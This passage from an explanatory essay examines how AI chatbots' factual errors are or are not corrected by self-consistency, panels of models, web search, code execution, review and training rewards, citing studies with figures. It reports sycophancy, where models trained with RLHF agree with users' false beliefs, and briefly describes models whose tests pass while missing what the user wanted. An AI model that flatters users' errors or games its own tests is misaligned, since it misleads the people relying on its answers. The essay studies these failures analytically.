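| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 46% | 17% | 0.31 |

Agreement among a model's answers was always some evidence that they were correct, but usually weak evidence. It was stronger evidence in mathematics, where there are a thousand possible answers and mistakes are less likely to coincide, than in science, where each question has only three wrong options. It was weaker evidence for the larger model, whose answers to the science questions agreed more often but were not correct more often.

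When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a science question, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every student who asked, even though the students had written their own prompts. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from their position in the list. Like the witnesses' dislike of Smith, a preference for the third option has nothing to do with which answer is true.

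Students did these runs as coursework, on models from 2025, and Ding had no record of the exact versions. A smaller run with known versions gave the same pattern. The larger model showed more agreement, and both models were 48% accurate. Whether current models behave the same way is an open question.

### Disagreement as a warning

If two samples contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and we can know this without looking anything up. When DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai three different birthdays, two had to be wrong even if the third had been right. Samples that agree, however, may all be right or all be wrong. Olsson likewise thinks incoherence has an important negative role, as a reason to reconsider our beliefs.

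Ding's figures suggest that disagreement can be informative even when agreement isn't. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, GPT-4.1's answers to the science questions were right 52% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 48%, which implies that its other answers were right only about 35% of the time. High agreement therefore meant accuracy only slightly above average, but low agreement meant accuracy well below it. When GPT-4.1 mini was told to reason step by step, both were informative. Its answers were right 72% of the time with high agreement and, by the same calculation, about 38% of the time without it. But a user who relies on disagreement to detect errors will still miss those that a model makes every time.

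### Asking a different model

Agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because the companies train on much of the same text and their models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one collection of tests, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match one time in three. The models matched substantially more often, and one pair, in which one model was built on a close relative of the other, matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, as one would expect. More accurate models also shared more errors, which is more worrying because a user who picks the two best models available may be picking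 two whose remaining errors overlap heavily.

Such overlap limits what a panel can achieve. Suppose *n* models are each right with probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between whether one is right and whether another is. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share that are right as

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

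If the n models were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. An average correlation of ρ multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the panel varies as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models would. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand models are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so by this formula they are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

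The majority of those nine was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges who are each right about 68% of the time. Unanimity was therefore good evidence, and much better than a bare majority, but unanimous answers were still wrong about one time in eleven rather than one in ten thousand.

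*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper concludes that no way of combining the answers could recover the models' collective knowledge without the correct answers to some of the questions. The failure of majority voting is not enough to show that every other method would fail. *Minority Sentinel*, for example, tries to use what happens in a debate between models to identify when the minority is right.

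Shared training text may not explain all of these matches. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that the raw figure depends partly on the questions, because a well-designed wrong option attracts almost everyone. Two law students who had never met might both choose it. For someone deciding whether to trust the models' agreement, why they chose the same false answer matters less than that they can all do so.

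### Asking a model to check its own answer

Our student might instead ask the chatbot whether it is sure. This gives the model no new evidence, because she could type the same words whether its answer was right or wrong. A second attempt can still help if the first was careless, but as with a separate checker, the gain depends on how many right answers it spoils. If the model is right half of the time, its accuracy improves as long as it corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. If it is right 90% of the time, it has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the share it corrects must be more than nine times the share it spoils.

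Ding's comparison of prompts gives some evidence about what extra reasoning can do, though it didn't involve asking for corrections. When students told GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, the share of its majority answers that were correct rose from 52% to 58% in science and from 36% to 44% in mathematics. Majority answers changed from wrong to right two to five times as often as from right to wrong. The model had no new information about the questions, so the gain came from better use of what it already had. Reynolds expects self-consistency to help for the same reason, mainly where the problem is a lack of coherence. Self-consistency can't check the facts, because that requires a signal independent of the model's own tendency to converge on an answer.

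### Why mathematics and logic are different

A model can often find its own mathematical mistakes without outside information. If it has output that 221 is prime, for example, multiplying 13 by 17 shows the error. No such calculation could show that Poland had moved its capital. Mathematical facts also don't change after training, and some answers are much easier to check than to find. Reynolds makes the related point that proofs and formal checking can correct errors without observation of the world.

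Checking an answer directly provides stronger evidence than agreement between samples. Even if a thousand samples call 221 prime, multiplying 13 by 17 shows that it is not. When different methods give the same number, their agreement is good evidence because they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Repeated runs of one method are weaker evidence because they may share a misreading of the question.

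Even in logic and mathematics, consistency is not enough to establish truth. Russell noted that we can't use coherence to establish the laws of logic, because we need those laws to say which claims conflict. Gödel's work shows that if Peano's axioms for arithmetic are consistent, they remain consistent when someone adds the false statement that they are *inconsistent*.

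## Live sources of correction and the errors they reduce

If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków after a chatbot's training ended, no consistency check would reveal the move. The chatbot would need new information from outside. Most current chatbots can search the web, run code or process images, so they could get that information in several ways. Reynolds expects each of these live sources to reduce the errors caused by its absence, but not most others. For example, a search engine can find Poland's current capital, but not how much lead is in the sample on a chemist's bench.

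### Searching for a record

When a chatbot searches, the model writes a query, and a surrounding program sends it to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. The model's parameters stay the same. For the answer to change to "Kraków", someone has to report the move, the search engine has to index the report, the query has to retrieve it, and the model has to use it.

Each step can fail while the chatbot still appears to have checked. An outdated index returns last year's page. A program that cuts documents into passages may return a rule without the exception in the next paragraph. Many systems search by comparing vectors, which can match a question's wording but not its subject, so a question about moving Poland's capital may bring up advice on moving capital out of Poland. Reynolds calls such a search "decorative" because it looks like consulting a source, but the relevant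 fact never reaches the answer.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested four models on two sets of short factual questions, and the current version of the paper reports tests from August 2026. The answers to 783 questions had been settled before the models' training data ended. The other 288 asked about things that had changed since, such as who runs a company now. The models could search up to twice but decided for themselves whether to do so. For comparison, Kale also wrote a program that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results:

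| Model | Settled facts, no search | Settled facts, own search | Changed facts, own search | Changed facts, Google results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 66% | 88% |

The models skipped the search on between 6% and 13% of questions about changed facts, and every answer they gave to these questions without searching was wrong. This is to be expected, since Kale chose questions whose answers had changed and the models' parameters are fixed.

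The last column suggests that many of the remaining errors came from the search and not from the model's inability to use what it found. Annotators who examined a sample of failed searches reached a similar conclusion. For three of the models, they blamed a poor query in 39–45% of cases and outdated or inadequate sources in 40–48%. In only 11–16% had the model received good evidence and failed to use it. (The figures for GPT-5 add up to more than 100%.)

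Search can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the questions about settled facts. Without search, it had answered 438 of these incorrectly, and searching corrected 295 of them (67%). But it also got 33 wrong that it had originally answered correctly, or 14% of its correct answers. This is a net benefit for a model that is initially wrong more often than right.

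Kale also reports that search makes models overconfident, but the figures don't quite support this. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time with search, so its average stated confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by at most nine percentage points. The reported calibration error is 17 points, so overconfidence can't explain all of it.

Search makes less difference on well-documented topics, where there are fewer errors to remove. OpenAI measured the share of false claims in longer answers from gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model. Enabling browsing reduced the rates on three tests from 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% to 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% respectively. The largest improvement was on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, which are full of dates and other details that training preserves poorly. OpenAI was testing its own model, and the test questions seem easier than what people actually ask. On real ChatGPT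 traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the same model's claims were incorrect.

### A real source that doesn't support the claim

Reynolds predicts that search should be especially good at reducing errors in titles, author lists and other identifying details, because a catalogue or web page usually gives them exactly. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, provide some evidence about this. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then looked for the source, read it where possible, and decided whether it existed and supported the claim. The table gives the share of claims that failed either test, except for programming, where it gives the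 share of answers with at least one made-up package or function:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
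| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

These rates are much higher than OpenAI's, partly because the questions are harder and partly because a true claim counts as a failure if the cited source doesn't support it. Search greatly reduced failures in research and medicine. Failures rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus 4.5 in programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

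For research questions, Fan and colleagues counted wrong or nonexistent references separately from claims that the cited reference didn't support. With search, wrong or nonexistent references fell by about four-fifths for both models, from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. This fits Reynolds's prediction fairly well. Search results give a paper's title and authors, but the evidence for a detailed claim is usually in the full text, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found.

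One of the failures concerned SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The citation was correct, but it supported a claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the cited paper, the answers should not change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would not have caught this error.

Conversation can also cause a model to repeat its earlier errors. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones. Each answer becomes part of the text the model processes next, so a made-up article can carry over into later answers the same way a search result can.

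Even when a model is given the right documents, its answers may not follow them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gave three products a collection of documents and asked questions about it, and 12 of the 40 answers contained something the documents did not support. These were 2 of 15 answers from Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. With so few answers, the differences between the products may be due to chance.

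### Calculators and programs that run

A calculator prevents mistakes in arithmetic, but the model still has to give it the right numbers, choose the right operation and copy the result correctly. If the model writes "I calculated this" without calling the calculator, its arithmetic is no more reliable, and the reader can't tell from those words that no call was made.

Running code does more, because it can reveal the model's errors. For example, if a model writes a function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, a test program can run it on 100 degrees and get 180 instead of 212. The error message, which includes both numbers, is put into the model's input. The model can then add the missing 32 and try again. This meets all five of Reynolds's conditions for corrective control unusually well. In particular, the computer's arithmetic does not come from the text the model learned from, and the message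 identifies the case that failed.

Errors that the tests don't cover can remain. If the only test of a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit function uses 0 degrees, a function that always returns 32 will pass. If the model also writes the tests, it may misread the request in the same way for both the program and the tests. A user who wants prices without tax could then get a program that includes tax and passes every test. Reynolds warns that passing the tests can become a substitute for doing what the user wanted.

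Running the code would expose many of the programming errors in HalluHard. For example, a Python program that imports a nonexistent package stops with an error at that line. Search can prevent the same mistake only if the model looks up the package and finds reliable documentation, which may be why search halved the error rate for one model but not the other.

Tools can also make a model rely on data rather than on what it learned in training. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore databases, including one of hospital records, and checked a sample of their findings for claims that were true but could not have come from the data. Most models made no such claims, and the rate for the others was below 5%. The check did not count false findings, so it shows that the models seldom substituted remembered facts for what was in the database, but not that they read the database correctly.

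### Images and measurements

A photograph can show whether there is a cup on the table, but not how hot the tea is. If the photograph includes a thermometer, the model may be able to read the temperature, but the measurement comes from the thermometer, so its errors will pass into the answer. Reynolds therefore expects images to help with recognising objects, but much less with tasks that require a calibrated measurement.

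An image does not always determine what a model says about it, either. Reynolds cites a 2023 study by Li and colleagues on image descriptions that mention objects not in the picture. A model that has learned from many captions of dinner tables might report a fork beside a plate when there isn't one. That part of the answer would come from training rather than from the image.

Changing an image, or any other input, is one way to test whether it affects a model's answer. If someone photographs a table with and without a fork and the model describes a fork both times, the picture is not controlling that part of the answer. The same test works for a chatbot connected to an instrument. If the chatbot gives the same figure for lead after a chemist has put in a very different sample, the connection has failed somewhere.

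Adding a sensor can also create conflicts. Reynolds imagines an inspector who thinks a platform looks level, while an instrument shows that its slope is outside the permitted range and technicians report that the instrument is working normally. No source automatically overrides the others. Deciding between them requires knowing how reliable each has been and whether it has caught the others' mistakes. A model that only receives the three reports may have no record of that.

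### Reviewers and consequences

A human reviewer can catch errors that no program would, if she has the evidence and the time to examine it. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to check just over 120 claims in ten answers about research papers. The work took around ten hours because they first had to understand the papers. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. A reviewer who spends one minute on each answer may notice a strange tone or an obvious falsehood, but she can't check each claim against its source.

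Automated review is faster but not as good. Fan and colleagues' judge agreed with the two postgraduates' shared verdicts on supporting content 87.9% of the time. The judge also had web search, which seems to help such checkers. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that supplying search results consistently improved models' ability to detect, locate and correct false claims. Weaker models gained more, but some still did worse than the best models did without search.

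Review can also be a formality. Reynolds compares it with the World Health Organization's checklist for surgical teams. Copying the checklist may achieve little if a hospital leaves out the coaching, coordination and feedback that made it work elsewhere. Similarly, a company could require a doctor to approve every answer from a medical chatbot, but give her forty answers a minute to review and no access to the patient's file.

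The last source of correction is feedback from a system's own actions. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. If a robot closes its gripper too hard and breaks a glass, the failure is immediate and its cause is obvious. If a chatbot recommends a diet and the user stops writing a month later, she may have been ill, bored or cured, so the feedback is late and ambiguous. Reynolds expects action to help most when the feedback is quick and points to the mistake.

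Success can also hide an error. A mechanic who replaces two parts at once may fix the car but still be wrong about which one was broken. Feedback from an action can correct only the beliefs that the action depended on. A robot with an outdated belief about Poland's capital could put glasses on shelves for years without that belief being corrected.

### Rewards that programs calculate

Tests and proof checkers can also supply the reward during training. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that pass.

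The checker may miss a wrong answer or make the same mistake as the model. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show which line of a two-hundred-line answer is wrong, so training may require many attempts to locate the error. But corrections from a good checker can make the model much better at programming or mathematics than imitating human text would.

Developers usually release a model without the checker used in training, so the released model keeps only what it learned from the checker's verdicts. If it gives a user an invalid proof, nothing rejects the proof unless someone connects a checker to the released system. This can be the same software used in training, but its verdict can now be added to the model's context and help correct the current error.

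### Raters who prefer agreement

People's ratings can also correct a model's factual errors, but only if the raters know the facts or look them up. Reynolds points out that training on approval can work perfectly and still make the answers less accurate. The model then tracks something real, which is what raters like, but users judge its answers by a different standard. The clearest case is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief.

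Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this happens in RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a second model, the reward model, that predicts which of two answers raters will prefer. If π₀(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x before this training, and r(x, y) is the reward, the ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

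where β is how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the original model.

Suppose a user says she thinks that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Before this training, the model agrees with her 40% of the time and corrects her 60% of the time. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, and that all answers of the same kind get the same reward. In the usual statistical model of such comparisons, the difference between the two rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), so the odds that the trained model agrees are

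(0.4/0.6) × (0.6/0.4)^β

When β is 1, the model agrees half the time. When β is 5, it agrees about 84% of the time, although the raters only mildly preferred agreement. If they had instead preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the same training with β at 5 would have reduced agreement to about 8%. So training amplifies whichever tendency the reward contains. It has less effect when the model rarely agrees before training. With β at 5 and raters who mildly prefer agreement, a model that agreed 1% of the time would rise to only about 7%.

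To find out how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers got the higher average score.

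They also tested whether this predicts what a chatbot will do. They sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples increased agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. The model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that rater feedback generally makes models less accurate. On most of the prompts, the average reward favoured the correction. The reward models were public, and the ones large developers use may be better or worse.

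*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that asking raters which answer is better does not distinguish better answers from more agreeable ones, so no amount of such data can solve the problem. This seems too strong. A rater who looks up the incompleteness theorem before choosing can prefer the correction because it is true, and the reward will then favour accuracy on that prompt. What the raters check probably matters more. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt, but they have not tested this. They also derive a penalty for agreement that would prevent training from increasing it. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and their case for the penalty is so far only mathematical.

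When developers reward correctness directly, a reward that favours false answers means they have specified the test badly. A reward based on approval may favour false answers and still be an accurate record of what people approved of.

### Records, measurements and a simpler explanation

Reynolds proposes a test of whether these additions correct different errors, using two sets of medical questions. The first set covers information in a guideline or other record, such as the usual dose of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The second requires current information about a particular patient, such as her weight today. The experimenters add a search tool, a measuring tool, both or neither. Search should mainly improve answers to the first set, and the measuring tool should mainly improve answers to the second.

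For example, suppose a model without tools answers 50% of the first set and 30% of the second correctly, and search raises these scores to 80% and 35%. Search has added 30 points on the first set and 5 on the second, as Reynolds expects. If it added 30 points on both, that would count against his prediction.

The experimenters would have to choose the questions carefully. Working out this patient's dose requires both the guideline and her weight, so either tool alone might not help much. To test the effect of the measurement, they could include the guideline in the question.

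The same pattern would appear if each tool just supplied more relevant information, with guidelines relevant to the first set and the patient's weight to the second. Reynolds accepts that his medical test cannot rule out this simpler explanation. The search results cannot rule it out either, because news of a company's new head is both a record that a search can reach and information the model lacked.

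The strength of this rival view depends on what counts as the information supplied. If it is only the material available to a system before it answers, the two views make different predictions about checkers with the same evidence and accuracy. Reynolds expects the checker that repeats fewer of the model's own mistakes to be more useful, while the rival view predicts no difference. If the information supplied is instead what each checker adds to what the system already has, the rival view can predict the difference, but only by including the independence between checker and model that Reynolds wanted to explain.

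A third version counts all the information that a system uses. It can fit any result, because one can always say afterwards that the better system used more information. Reynolds accepts that performance alone could never refute this version, but argues that it would not help anyone decide which tool to add. That seems right, though it also means that his own account must predict results or guide the choice of tools better than the first two versions do.

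He has so far compared them only on simulated data from four artificial worlds whose rules he set. In the first, he made results depend on whether a system acts on the errors it detects and left this out of the rival model, which guaranteed that his account would do better. In the second, the version of the rival model that includes what each source adds was sufficient. In the third, the distinctions he draws did produce the results, but the measurements were too noisy for his account to be of practical use. In the fourth, his account predicted repairs better but was no better for choosing which tool to add, which is what someone building a medical chatbot would most want to know.
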